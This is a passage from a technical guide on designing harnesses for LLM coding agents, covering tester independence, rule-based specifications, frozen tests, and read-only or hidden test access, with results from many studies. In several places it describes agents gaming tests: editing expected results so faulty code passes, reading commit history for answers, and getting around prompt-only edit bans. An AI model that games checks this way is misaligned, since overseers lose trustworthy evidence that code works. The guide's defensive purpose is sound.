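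The tester can also learn what the code does by running the finished program. If it is unsure what the function should return for an order of 50, it can call the function, get 0 and copy that into the test. The compiled file that Hamdi and colleagues gave their tester does little to hide the code, because compiled Python keeps many names and constants, and a standard tool can list its instructions. If the tester must be able to run the program, the harness can require it to record the expected results first.

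An agent that sees the code is more likely to build its faults into the tests if it revises them until they pass. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) injected small faults into 145 real changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and had up to six turns to produce a passing test. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one case, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, and the test required the resulting error. Of the tests that passed only on the faulty code, 83% to 91% still did so at the end of the project history studied. The model had no separate specification to work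 from. A tester that has one would probably do better, but it should still never change an expected result just because the code returned something else.

Hiding the source code is not enough if the tester can read a commit message such as "make delivery free from 50". Charoosaei and colleagues note that test generators commonly use commit messages and code differences. A similar problem arises when agents being evaluated can find the answer in a project's history. In the evaluations for *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the researchers disabled `git log` and `git show`. Where an agent's settings did not allow this, they searched its transcript and counted any success that involved those commands as a failure.

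Checking afterwards wastes the whole run if it finds a violation. Blocking two commands leaves others available, such as `git diff`. A simpler solution is to give the tester a separate copy of the repository that ends at the commit before the implementer started. The tester keeps the older history, which may explain existing behaviour, but the team has to maintain two copies and combine the tests and code later.

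A coordinating agent that has read the code can pass the implementer's interpretation of the specification to the tester in what looks like a neutral summary. The nearest evidence comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that providing a summary reduced performance slightly more than showing the code did, although their experiment did not involve agents passing summaries to each other. The harness can avoid the problem by assembling the tester's prompt from fixed files, with no text from the coordinator. The coordinator then cannot warn the tester about a known difficulty or tell it which features have changed, so the specification has to include that information.

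### What the tester gains from reading the code

A tester that can read the code can choose inputs that the code is likely to handle wrongly. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that should find the next palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. The faulty version works for multiples of ten, so a test with 120 passes, but a tester that had read the code would know to try 123, which reveals the error.

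In experiments with small models (at most 32 billion parameters), models that saw only the description lacked the information to reliably choose inputs that would expose an error. However, the inputs most likely to expose an error were often difficult edge cases, and the models were worse at predicting the correct output for these.

*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the skill of finding an input that reveals a bug from the skill of giving the correct output for it. One trained model got fewer expected outputs right than another when each chose its own inputs, but slightly more right when both were given the same inputs, so its lower accuracy came from choosing harder inputs. Testers that read the code may also get some expected outputs wrong because they choose harder inputs.

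The effect of showing a tester the code depends heavily on whether the code is correct. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests from a description alone, with a correct program added, or with a faulty program added. Averaged over three benchmarks, 72% of the tests were accurate with the description alone, and the tests detected 41% of a set of faulty programs. Adding correct code raised these figures to 74% and 47%, while adding faulty code lowered them to 47% and 38%. Correct code therefore helped, but a tester cannot know in advance whether the code is correct.

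Sion and April propose a compromise in which the tester works in two phases. It first writes tests from the specification and the public interface, and the harness freezes them. It then receives a read-only copy of the program and may add more tests. In their experiment, the tester also received up to six seeded faults that its tests had missed. The added tests can cover details that the specification doesn't mention, such as a branch that handles unusually large orders.

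The first phase caught most of the faults, and the second caught a few more. Typical token use per service rose from about 67,000 for a tester that saw only the specification to 126,000 for both phases. The phases have to come in this order because a tester that has read the code can no longer interpret the specification independently of the code. Sion and April deliberately left some points open in one specification. Testers that started without the code asked about two of these points in most runs, but testers on the same model that had the code from the start never did.

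Tests added in the second phase still need expected results based on the specification. In a stricter arrangement, which none of these studies tried, one agent would read the code and propose inputs, and another that had never seen the code would supply the expected results. This would require a third agent and a specification detailed enough to determine the result for each proposed input.

### A checklist for the tester's context

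Withholding too much from the tester produces tests that don't run. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), a model with too little information about the surrounding class wrote a test that failed to compile because it relied on a missing method. So the tester needs the signatures of the functions it will call, meaning their names, parameters and return types. Signatures can also pass the implementer's misreading on to the tester. A parameter called `free_from` suggests that an order of 50 qualifies, while `threshold` leaves that unclear. The team should therefore agree on the signatures before the implementer starts.

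Pass to the tester:

- the approved specification, word for word, including the user's later clarifications
- the public signatures, import paths and error types
- the commands for building the project and running the tests, with the versions of the language and test framework
- existing code and tests from before the implementer's change, except any function that the implementer is repairing
- compilation errors from the tester's own tests

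Withhold until the tester has written and frozen its first set of tests:

- the implementer's conversation, plan and notes
- new or changed function bodies, including their comments
- the implementer's own tests
- commit messages, code differences and pull-request descriptions for the current change
- outputs from the new program
- summaries by any agent that has read the new code

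## Giving the tester a specification to work from

The tester's most important input is the approved specification, but many projects have only a short request. If the tester receives only the same request as the implementer, it has to guess any result the request doesn't specify. Even the shop's line, "orders over 50 ship free, others pay 5", does not cover an order with a negative total, which a refund might produce. An implementer that overlooks this case will charge 5. A tester running on the same model may overlook it too, leaving the case untested. If the tester does notice it, it has to invent the expected result and may require an error where the shop wanted a fee of 0.

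### Guessing from habit

*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much vague requirements weaken the tests that models write. It used 106 requirements for three web services, each in a precise and a vague version, and 228 seeded faults that each broke one requirement. Ten models wrote one test per requirement without running the service. With precise wording, tests from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 92% of the faults. Vague wording lowered every model's score, typically by 26 to 40 percentage points, and the strongest models all scored between 49% and 54%. The precise versions list the steps to take and the values to check, almost as a test case would, so ordinary specifications would probably help less.

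When the strongest models got an expected result wrong, they had often relied on general conventions for web services. For example, a test would expect error code 422 where the service returned 400. An implementer on the same model could rely on the same conventions. *ClarEval* (2026) describes a similar habit in coding agents, which often ignore an ambiguity and choose the most likely meaning, such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows.

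*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that the same model frequently wrote incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous request several times. A second agent will therefore sometimes interpret the request differently from the first, and their disagreement will expose the ambiguity.

### An experiment that changed what the tester knew

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested how much a specification helps by giving it to the tester in one condition and withholding it in another. The main experiment used eight small Python functions, each with a short request that seemed complete but left out real edge cases. For example, the request for `clamp`, which limits a number to a given range, left out what to do if the lower limit is above the upper one. Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote four or five rules for each function, and those for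 `clamp` required an error in that case.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three programs per function from the request alone. Of the 48 programs, 30 were faulty.
2. Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for each program without seeing it. In one condition it received the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs, errors and boundary values. In the other it received the request and the rules, and wrote one test per rule. The number of tests was the same in both.
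3. A model repaired the program using the failing tests.
4. A hand-written test suite, which no model ever saw, judged the final program. It was broader than the list of rules.

Haeri and Ghelichi ran three further conditions on the same programs for comparison.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No tester | – | 38% |
| Request only | 0 | 38% |
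| Request only, twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| Request and instruction to cover edge cases | 18 | 60% |
| Request and rules | 30 | 100% |

They then added Claude Opus 4.8 as a third implementer and gave the tester without rules a second round of repair. For each of the three implementers, 62% of the final programs were correct with that tester, compared with 100% when the tester had the rules.

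The content of the rules mattered far more than the list format. When the tester received the same rules as a paragraph of prose, it caught 27 of the 30 faulty programs. When it had no rules but had to divide the task into separate behaviours and write a test for each, it caught only two.

The rules also reduced false alarms. On three other functions, the tester without rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, and the tester with rules in none. In one case, the tester without rules made the same wrong guess about one of these functions in three separate runs. The function converts a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. The tester tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string.

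More tests from the same tester did little to make up for the missing rules. In six further functions, the correct handling of edge cases depended on outside standards and common conventions, such as the format of an internet address. One suite written without these rules caught 9 of 29 faulty programs. Two suites together caught 15, and eight together caught no more than that. The tester kept trying the same obvious inputs and never tried others, such as an address with extra leading zeros. A single suite written with the rules caught all 29.

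Giving the tester rules no longer helped when the difficulty lay in the algorithm. On eight such functions, the implementers wrote 45 valid programs with no faults, so the tests had nothing to catch. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried 24 problems from HumanEval+, where the descriptions are fairly complete. Only 22 of 360 programs were faulty, and the tester caught 13 of them with rules and 14 without.

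### New information or a new agent

In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, the tester with rules had information that the implementer never received. Every condition with tests used a separate tester, so the 38-point gain measures the value of that information, and the experiment does not show whether separating the roles helps. The missing rules reached the repair step through the failing tests. Giving the rules to the implementer might have prevented many of the faults without any tests, but no condition tried this.

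New information helped even when the tester and the implementer were the same model. When Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the experiment on 12 functions with one model in every role, the rules raised the share of correct final programs by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.3-codex and by 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that if programs improve when the model sees tests before coding, the cause may be the order of work or the extra information in the tests. Similarly, if a team gets better results after adding a tester that has a document the implementer lacks, the cause may be the separate tester or the extra information in the document. Giving both agents the same document rules out the second explanation.

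The size of the gain also depends on the choice of tasks. Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately chose requests with unstated edge cases, because the effect does not appear without them. Across 18 such functions, the rules improved the final programs on nine and made no difference on the other nine. If the rules had no effect, each of the nine differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all nine would favour the rules is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002. This is good evidence that the rules helped on such tasks, but the 38-point gain may not carry over to a project with a fuller specification.

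The tester's ability to find edge cases without the rules also varied. When Haeri and Ghelichi ran Sonnet 4.6 through a different service, it caught all 30 faulty programs without the rules, compared with 18 in the main experiment. On that service, Opus 4.8 caught 50% without the rules and 100% with them. The rules didn't lower detection for any of the six testers, but the gain ranged from zero to 50 percentage points.

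Rules that the faulty code breaks may also protect a tester that has seen that code. In a check on 24 faulty programs, the tester without rules caught seven when it had not seen the code and none when it had. The tester with rules caught all 24 either way. The general descriptions that Konstantinou and colleagues used gave little such protection. Specific rules probably protect better because a rule such as "raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one" leaves the tester little room to accept what the code does.

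### What agents miss even with a full specification

Requirements that developers write for their own projects often leave gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* evaluated agents on 5,086 developer-written requirements from eight open-source projects. The agent setup with the most passing tests produced one for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of the requirements got a test that passed and also caught every seeded fault that the developers' own test caught. Between 90% and 99% of the passing tests that missed faults were weak where the requirement left the starting situation ambiguous or did not state the expected result.

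TestSuiteBench, the benchmark of 165 applications by Egashira and colleagues, removes most of this vagueness. Its specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words in 23 sections. To refine them, the researchers had agents write trial programs and test suites, then used a model to decide whether the agent or the specification was at fault for each failure. They revised the specifications until these caused fewer than 5% of the failing tests. Nearly all the other failures came from bad tests or problems with the test environment. However, the researchers told the model to blame the test if the most natural reading of the specification would have avoided the failure, even where the specification did not state the behaviour explicitly, so a stricter rule would attribute more failures to the specifications.

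With these specifications, 88% of the agents' tests were valid on average, but their suites caught only 19.3% to 55.5% of the seeded faults. To check whether remaining uncertainty about the expected results was the cause, Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run a correct version of each program. Its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. The agent already got most expected results right but tested too little, and its suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites.

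Some tests also checked too little. In one application, Claude Opus 5 had to test a command that generates a script for a particular command-line shell. Its test ran the command but checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so it still passed when a seeded fault made the program generate a script for a different shell.

A detailed specification still makes a large difference. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the detailed specifications for 30 applications with the developers' official documentation, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and the model wrote 40% fewer tests. Unclear documentation also caused three times as many failures per test.

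Adding testers that used other models helped much less. Claude Opus 5 alone caught 54% of all the seeded faults. Combining its test suites with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the same specification, raised this to 59%.

### Listing the rules

The first practical step is to turn the request into numbered rules that a test can check. For the shop, the list might be:

- R1: If the total is greater than 50, the fee is 0.
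- R2: If the total is from 0 to 50, the fee is 5.
- R3: If the total is negative, the function raises an error.

Both agents should receive the list. Withholding it from the implementer was useful in an experiment, but in a real project it only creates avoidable faults.

A model can draft the rules, but someone who knows the intended behaviour has to check them. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet 4.6 derive rules from the requests for their eight main functions. The resulting tests caught 47% of the faulty programs, because the model mostly restated what the requests already covered. When they prompted the model for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught all the faulty programs but also rejected 33% of the correct ones. One invented rule required a function that reads Roman numerals to reject lower-case letters, which the reference solution accepts. Haeri and Ghelichi counted only five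 rules across the eight functions that a person needed to add or correct.

A specification should cover error and boundary rules first. When the tester received only one rule per function, it caught 70% of the faulty programs if the rule described an invalid input or an error, and none if the rule described ordinary use.

Missing rules and wrong rules cause different problems. On the five functions with faulty programs, removing the rules about invalid input reduced detections from 30 out of 30 to six, although the remaining tests were all accurate. Adding a rule that described the faulty behavior as correct left detections at 30, but 15 of the 87 tests then had wrong expected results. Haeri and Ghelichi argue that both problems are visible, but this seems too optimistic about missing rules, since a missing test cannot fail and the team sees only a passing suite. A reviewer should therefore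 check the rules for omissions as well as errors.

### Writing at least one test per rule

Measuring which lines of code the tests run won't reveal a rule that the implementer forgot. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m and must return −1 if n is greater than m. If the implementer leaves out that check, two ordinary tests can run every line and pass. Only a test with n greater than m exposes the fault, and it runs no additional lines.

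Their alternative is to measure which requirements the tests cover. A model judges whether a test follows from the requirements, and the method then increases the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this raises the model's confidence that the test follows, the requirement counts as covered. Tests guided by this measure revealed 49% of the faults on HumanEval and 57% on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

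The method needs access to the model's internal attention, which most commercial services do not provide. A simpler check is to have the tester label every test with a rule number and have the harness reject any suite that lacks a test for a rule. Instructing the tester to cover every rule is not enough, because Egashira and colleagues had already instructed their agents to write at least one meaningful test per documented behaviour, and the agents still missed many.

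The label does not show that the test is good. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, a function that divides a list into chunks had to reject any chunk size below 1. The tester tried 0, which already caused an error, and so missed a program that accepted −1. A rule with a numerical limit needs several tests. For the shop, they should cover orders of exactly 50, just over 50 and well over 50, as well as 0 and at least two negative totals.

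### Recording open questions

Some cases will remain that the rules do not settle. The tester should write these down and leave them out of the tests until someone answers. Testers can do this if the harness gives them a place for it, and those in Sion and April's experiment asked about points that the specification left open. A useful entry names an input and the results it could have:

```text
Q1: An order of 60 has a discount of 15. What is the fee?
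    0 if R1 uses the total before the discount
    5 if R1 uses the total after the discount
```

A request for "more details" is much less useful. *ClarEval* lists such general questions as one way agents fail to resolve an ambiguity, along with inventing a constraint and carrying on. The person who answers Q1 only has to choose between two fees. The answer then goes into the specification, where both agents can read it, and the tester adds the test.

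Waiting for an answer can delay the work, and an agent may ask about cases that hardly matter. The team can let the implementer continue with the settled rules in the meantime, as long as nobody treats the open cases as tested.

Guesses can still get into the suite, so each test needs a record of where its expected result came from. Liang and colleagues recommend noting who proposed the input, who determined the expected output and what confirmed it. For an order of exactly 50, the tester proposed the input and the fee came from R2. If an expected result comes only from the tester's judgement, the case belongs on the list of questions.

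## Checking and freezing the tests before they guide the code

A tester with a clear specification and no view of the new code will still write some wrong tests, but the harness can filter out some of them before the implementer starts working towards them. The harness in ExecCritic, the bug-repair framework whose tester caught the empty-list bug in Django, does this by running each test on the unrepaired program before freezing the test. When Tao and colleagues used the same open model, Qwen-3.5-35B, in both roles without further training, the frozen tests made the repairs worse.

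### From a bug report to a frozen test

The tester receives the bug report and a copy of the project that still contains the bug. It has no access to the implementer's work, the developers' own fix or the official tests, and its prompt forbids searching the project's history. It has 60 turns to submit a test patch, which adds or changes test files, and a command that runs exactly those tests. It also submits a behaviour contract, a short file that describes what the test checks and why.

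Suppose someone reports that the shop's program gives free delivery on orders of exactly 50. The contract might read:

```json
{
  "entrypoint": "shipping_fee(total)",
  "trigger": "an order of exactly 50",
  "expected_output": "a fee of 5",
  "issue_evidence": ["orders over 50 ship free, others pay 5"],
  "alternative_hypotheses": ["'over 50' includes 50"],
  "non_assertions": ["how the program rounds totals"],
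  "test_nodes": ["test_order_of_exactly_50"]
}
```

To fill this in, the tester must consider another reading of the requirement and list the details it deliberately left unchecked. The harness checks that every field is present and that the command selects the named tests, but not whether the evidence supports the expected result.

The harness then runs the command on a clean copy of the unrepaired project. The test must run and fail because of the program's behaviour, so a missing library or a time-out doesn't count. If the test passes or cannot run, the tester receives a short diagnosis and can try again, up to a total of five submissions. The harness freezes the first test that meets the requirement. If none does, the implementer's first patch goes to the official tests without revision.

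The implementer writes the first patch from the bug report alone. The harness applies it to a fresh copy of the project, runs the frozen test and returns the result with at most 6,000 characters of detail, including the end of the test's output. The test file stays hidden, although an error message can reveal some of its lines. If the test passes, the harness submits the patch immediately. If it fails, the implementer can revise the patch up to five times, with 40 turns for each revision, or submit it anyway if the test seems wrong. After a fifth unsuccessful revision, the harness submits the latest patch.

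In one run, the documentation tool Sphinx had a bug that garbled the parameter type `dict(str, str)` by splitting it at the comma. The implementer first changed an unrelated parser. The frozen test's output showed the garbled text beside the expected text, and within two revisions the implementer found and fixed the right parser.

### What a failure on the unrepaired code proves

A clean failure on the unrepaired program proves that the test runs and that the program does not behave as the test requires. This rules out tests that would pass whether or not the bug was fixed.

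Tests that pass even on the buggy code are common when nobody filters them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that agents ran while repairing 110 bugs, then replayed them on the original code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% also passed on the original code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent finished with no better evidence than such checks. Telling the agent when a check also passed on the original code lowered that share by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder, but the number of successful repairs did not detectably change.

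The gate cannot prove that the expected result is right. The shop's unrepaired function charges 0 for an order of exactly 50, so a test that expects 5 and a test that expects 4 both fail cleanly. A test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 80 would also get through the gate, although it has nothing to do with the bug and the correct program would fail it. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out the same limit in an earlier system, whose check on the unrepaired code could not confirm that a test failed for the reported reason.

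To measure how many tests were valid, Tao and colleagues also ran them on the developers' fix. Let B be 1 if the test fails cleanly on the unrepaired code and 0 otherwise, and let G be 1 if it passes on the developers' fix and 0 otherwise. The test counts as valid if

Q = B × G = 1.

This was only an evaluation step and did not affect which tests reached the implementer. A team with an open bug has no fix to test against, so it can measure B but not G.

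The gate is less useful for new features. If the function does not exist yet, nearly every test of it fails, whether the expected result is right or wrong. Xu and Wu excluded from their comparison any tests that could not run on the original code because they needed something the repair had added.

### When frozen tests make the result worse

Tao and colleagues measured the resolved rate, the share of bugs for which the final patch passes all the official tests. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs whose reports people had checked for enough information. The implementer in this table is always the untrained Qwen model, and each rate is an average of three repair runs.

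| Source of the frozen test | Bugs with a valid test | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| No frozen test | – | 61.2% |
| Untrained Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% |

With the Qwen tester, the harness lost a net 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 bugs. This happened even though the tester had its own context and never saw the patch, and the implementer could not change the test. The likely cause is that the harness froze a valid test for only 22.2% of the bugs. For the rest, either no test passed the gate and the first patch stayed unchanged, or the harness froze an invalid test.

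An invalid test does the most harm when the first patch is already correct. If the frozen test requires a fee of 5 for an order of 80, the correct shipping function fails, and the implementer may break it to satisfy the test. The prompt warns that the test may be wrong and allows the implementer to submit a failing patch, but this did not prevent a net loss. The rule of submitting the latest patch adds to the harm, because the correct first version may be five revisions back.

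The change in the resolved rate is the share of bugs where revision fixes a wrong patch, minus the share where it breaks a correct one. Since 61.2% of the first patches were already correct, revision could break more patches than it could fix. A better implementer starts with more correct patches, so a poor tester can cause it to break more of them.

Using the same model in both roles can lower the rate, but with GPT-5.6 in both, frozen tests raised it from 81.5% to 85.7%. That is about half the improvement from the official tests, which raised it to 89.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, frozen tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one focused test covers too little there. Half the tasks in SWE-bench Pro have three or more official tests that the repair must turn from failing to passing, compared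 with a median of one in SWE-bench Verified. The harness submits a patch as soon as the frozen test passes, so the implementer gets no feedback on behaviour that the test doesn't cover.

These comparisons show how much the quality of the tests matters, but they don't measure the benefit of a separate tester. The baseline implementer had no frozen test but could still run its own checks. No condition had the implementer write a test that the harness then froze.

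*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework with frozen tests, also depended heavily on their quality. It used Claude Sonnet 4 as the tester and GPT-5 as the implementer. It resolved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified with human-written tests but only 68.0% with generated ones. It resolved 93.3% of the bugs for which every generated test was valid, but those bugs may have been easier to begin with, so test validity may not explain the whole difference. When no patch passes every test, TDFlow submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking existing ones, which is probably safer than submitting the latest patch.

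Han and colleagues mainly blame the weaker results with generated tests on having no way to correct a wrong test. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a tester that also requires its tests to fail on the unrepaired code but can edit them later if the implementer's feedback points to a fault in them.

Even a test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it can reject other correct repairs. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 difficult tasks. Tests from GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. They were valid on 59.3% of the tasks but judged every patch correctly on only 9.2%, and no other model did better on that measure. One GPT-5.6-sol test for the web server Caddy rejected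 a correct patch for not producing an error when a setting was empty, a case the bug report didn't mention.

### Training the two roles separately

Tao and colleagues then trained one copy of the Qwen model as a tester and another as an implementer. The tester first learned to imitate 5,000 recorded sessions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model at this task. Next, during reinforcement learning, it made eight attempts at each bug, and training made the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. The rewards depended on the developers' fix and up to eight other patches that the researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect, all hidden from the tester.

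To score a valid test on these patches, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of correct patches that pass + share of incorrect patches that fail).

A test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of the four incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0.75) = 0.875.

| Result of the tester's attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable submission | −0.2 |
| Usable submission, but not a valid test | 0 |
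| Valid test, BA below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Valid test, BA from 0.8 to just below 1 | 0.5 |
| Valid test, BA of 1 | 1.0 |

Imitating recorded sessions raised the share of bugs with a valid test from 22.2% to 39.6%, and doubling the number of sessions did not raise it further. Reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%, using a reward that was halved if a successful attempt took over eight turns more than the shortest one. The training used only Python projects, and results in other languages varied widely, with valid tests for 66.7% of bugs in Rust, 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. A team should therefore measure validity on its own kind of project before it lets frozen tests guide repairs.

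For each bug, the implementer practised with one official test that it could not read. It earned 1.5 points if its first patch passed both that test and the full official suite, and 1.0 if it needed revisions to pass both. A patch that passed only the practice test earned 0.2, and one that failed the practice test earned 0.1. Changing the tests earned nothing. The bonus for a correct first patch was meant to stop the implementer from leaving mistakes for the test to find. Without the bonus, 66.4% of first patches were correct, compared with 68.3% with it.

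Wrong tests can also harm training. When generated tests replaced the official ones during practice, a correct patch that failed an invalid test received a reward of only 0.1. The implementer trained this way resolved 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.6% for the one trained with official tests.

The trained tester and trained implementer together reached that 72.6%, which is 11.4 percentage points above the untrained implementer with no frozen test. Better first patches account for 7.1 of those points, and the frozen tests and revisions for the other 4.3. Tests from the untrained tester still lowered the trained implementer's rate, from 68.3% to 64.6%, while tests from the trained tester raised the untrained implementer's rate from 61.2% to 64.1%. If a team can train only one of the two, these results suggest training the implementer, because it resolved more bugs without any frozen test than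 the untrained implementer did with the trained tester's help.

Tao and colleagues state that the 11.4-point gain is not compute-matched. The full system used extra computation to write the tests and revise the patches, while the baseline stopped after its first patch. In the 120 repair attempts that went on to revision, the implementer averaged only 13 more turns, but that figure excludes the tester's work. An implementer given the same extra computation to check its own patch or start over might also have gained some of the 4.3 points.

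### Other checks that need no reference solution

A team without a reference solution can still look for several kinds of faulty test. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) classified 435 invalid tests out of 994 that two tools had generated with small OpenAI models. Of these, 258 had mechanical problems, usually a broken test environment or a wrong call to a library. Another 158 had the wrong input, assertion or steps, and only 19 came from a misread requirement. Running the tests should expose many of the mechanical problems if the harness can distinguish a broken test from a faulty program. With one of the tools, switching to the stronger model cut the share of invalid tests from 91.8% to 39.2%, but misread requirements rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.4% of all tests. As testers improve, the remaining mistakes may therefore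 be harder to catch automatically.

#### Matching the failure to the bug report

A second model can compare the bug report with the test's error output and reject a test that fails for an unrelated reason. *ReProAgent* (2026) and *Echo* (2026) describe this kind of review. The review could catch the test that expects a fee of 5 for an order of 80 when the report concerns an order of 50. But a reviewer that misreads the report the same way the tester did will approve the wrong test.

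Echo also runs the test on patches that a model has already written for the bug. It accepts a test that fails on the original code and passes on a patched version. Otherwise, it has the model rewrite the test. The patches substitute for the developers' fix, but if a patch is wrong, the rewritten test may share its mistake.

#### Running the test several times

Repeated runs on unchanged code catch flaky tests, whose results vary because of timing, random numbers or leftover files. A test that fails at random half the time has a 50% chance of getting through a gate that requires one failure, but only about a 3% chance if the gate requires five in a row. Xu and Wu excluded any check whose result changed on a replay, and Lu and colleagues gave a test no credit for a result that remained unstable. The extra runs use machine time but no model calls. They cannot catch a test that is wrong in the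 same way every time.

#### Seeding faults

Seeding faults into a program reveals tests that check too little. The program must already work, so before a repair the team can use this method only to check tests of existing behaviour. To check tests of the new behaviour, the team must wait for a patch that passes the frozen test. If the tests miss a fault seeded into that patch, the tester can add another test without changing the frozen one.

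A high fault detection rate can be misleading on its own, because a test that fails on every program catches every fault. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the share of correct programs that the tests reject. The correct programs should use different algorithms and make different permitted choices, so that they expose tests that demand details the specification leaves open. The GPT-5.6-sol tests on SWEPatchTest would have looked strong if Lu and colleagues had measured only how many incorrect patches the tests rejected. Most teams don't have several programs they know to be correct, but for an important function they could have a person check two or three.

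#### Comparing independent answers

The harness can give several testers the same input and ask each for the expected result. If two answer 5 for an order of exactly 50 and one answers 0, at least one is wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper version that has one model complete the same test several times and keeps the most common version. This raised the share of valid tests by 7% to 19%.

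Their full method, ConVerTest, also has the model write several candidate programs and runs every test on every program. It groups the programs that pass the same tests and gives each group a score:

score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group).

ConVerTest treats a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and discards the tests that program fails. The share of valid tests rose by up to 39%.

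This method can also discard the only test that would expose a bug. Suppose four of five shipping functions give free delivery at exactly 50, and the fifth correctly charges 5. Of ten tests, one checks that delivery at exactly 50 is free, one checks that it costs 5, and the other eight pass on all five functions. Each function passes nine tests. The four wrong functions, as a group, score 9 × √4 = 18, while the correct function scores 9 × √1 = 9. ConVerTest would therefore choose one of the wrong functions and discard the test that checks for a charge of 5.

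*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that programs that agree may share a defect. Poor tests can also make programs seem to agree more than they do. In *NoTB* (2026), which studied AI-written hardware designs, when designs from at least four models behaved alike in simulation, 43% to 84% of them were correct, depending on which model had written the tests. In one task, the tests grouped four incorrect designs with sixteen correct ones because they included no input that would separate them. A formal equivalence check, which compares designs mathematically instead of relying on chosen inputs, raised the share of agreeing designs that were correct to 94.7%.

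A formal check of this kind is impractical for most software. When answers disagree, a harness can still add the disputed input to the list of open questions instead of discarding the minority answer, so that a person can settle it before the harness freezes the test.

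## Making the tests read-only or hiding them

Freezing a test protects it only if the implementer cannot change the copy used to check the code. ExecCritic's harness also hides the test from the implementer. Many teams leave the tests beside the code and only ask the agent not to change them. Each arrangement prevents some ways of passing the tests without meeting the specification, but not others.

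### Four levels of access

| Access | How a team sets it up | What the implementer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The tests sit in the implementer's working copy | Edit or delete tests, or fit the code to them |
| Instruction not to edit | A line in the prompt or in a rules file | The same, by ignoring the line |
| Read-only | File permissions, a read-only mount, or restoring the tests before scoring | Fit the code to tests it can read |
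| Hidden | A separate container or repository | Search for a leaked copy or solution, or learn from reported results |

An implementer with full access to the tests can save time by fixing a wrong import in one, but it can also change an expected fee from 5 to 0 so that faulty code passes. An instruction not to edit the tests takes one line to write, but nothing enforces it.

File permissions can keep the tests read-only if the implementer runs as a user who doesn't own them, since a file's owner can make it writable again. That user must also lack write access to the test folder, because on Linux and macOS, write access to a folder is usually enough to delete a file and replace it. Mounting the test folder read-only in the implementer's container solves both problems.

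Alternatively, the harness can let the implementer edit the tests and then restore the frozen ones before the scoring run. This works with any agent tool, but the implementer's own runs use the edited tests, so it may stop when those pass even though the frozen ones would fail. If the harness restores only the test files, the implementer also still controls the settings that decide which tests run. It is safer to copy the implementer's source files into a clean copy of the project that already has the frozen tests and settings.

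The team can hide the tests by storing them where the implementer's account cannot open them. The harness copies each submitted version there, runs the tests and returns only the results the team allows. Because the submitted code runs in the same place as the tests, it could read them and print their contents, which the implementer would see if the harness returned the output unfiltered.

### Tests that contradict the specification

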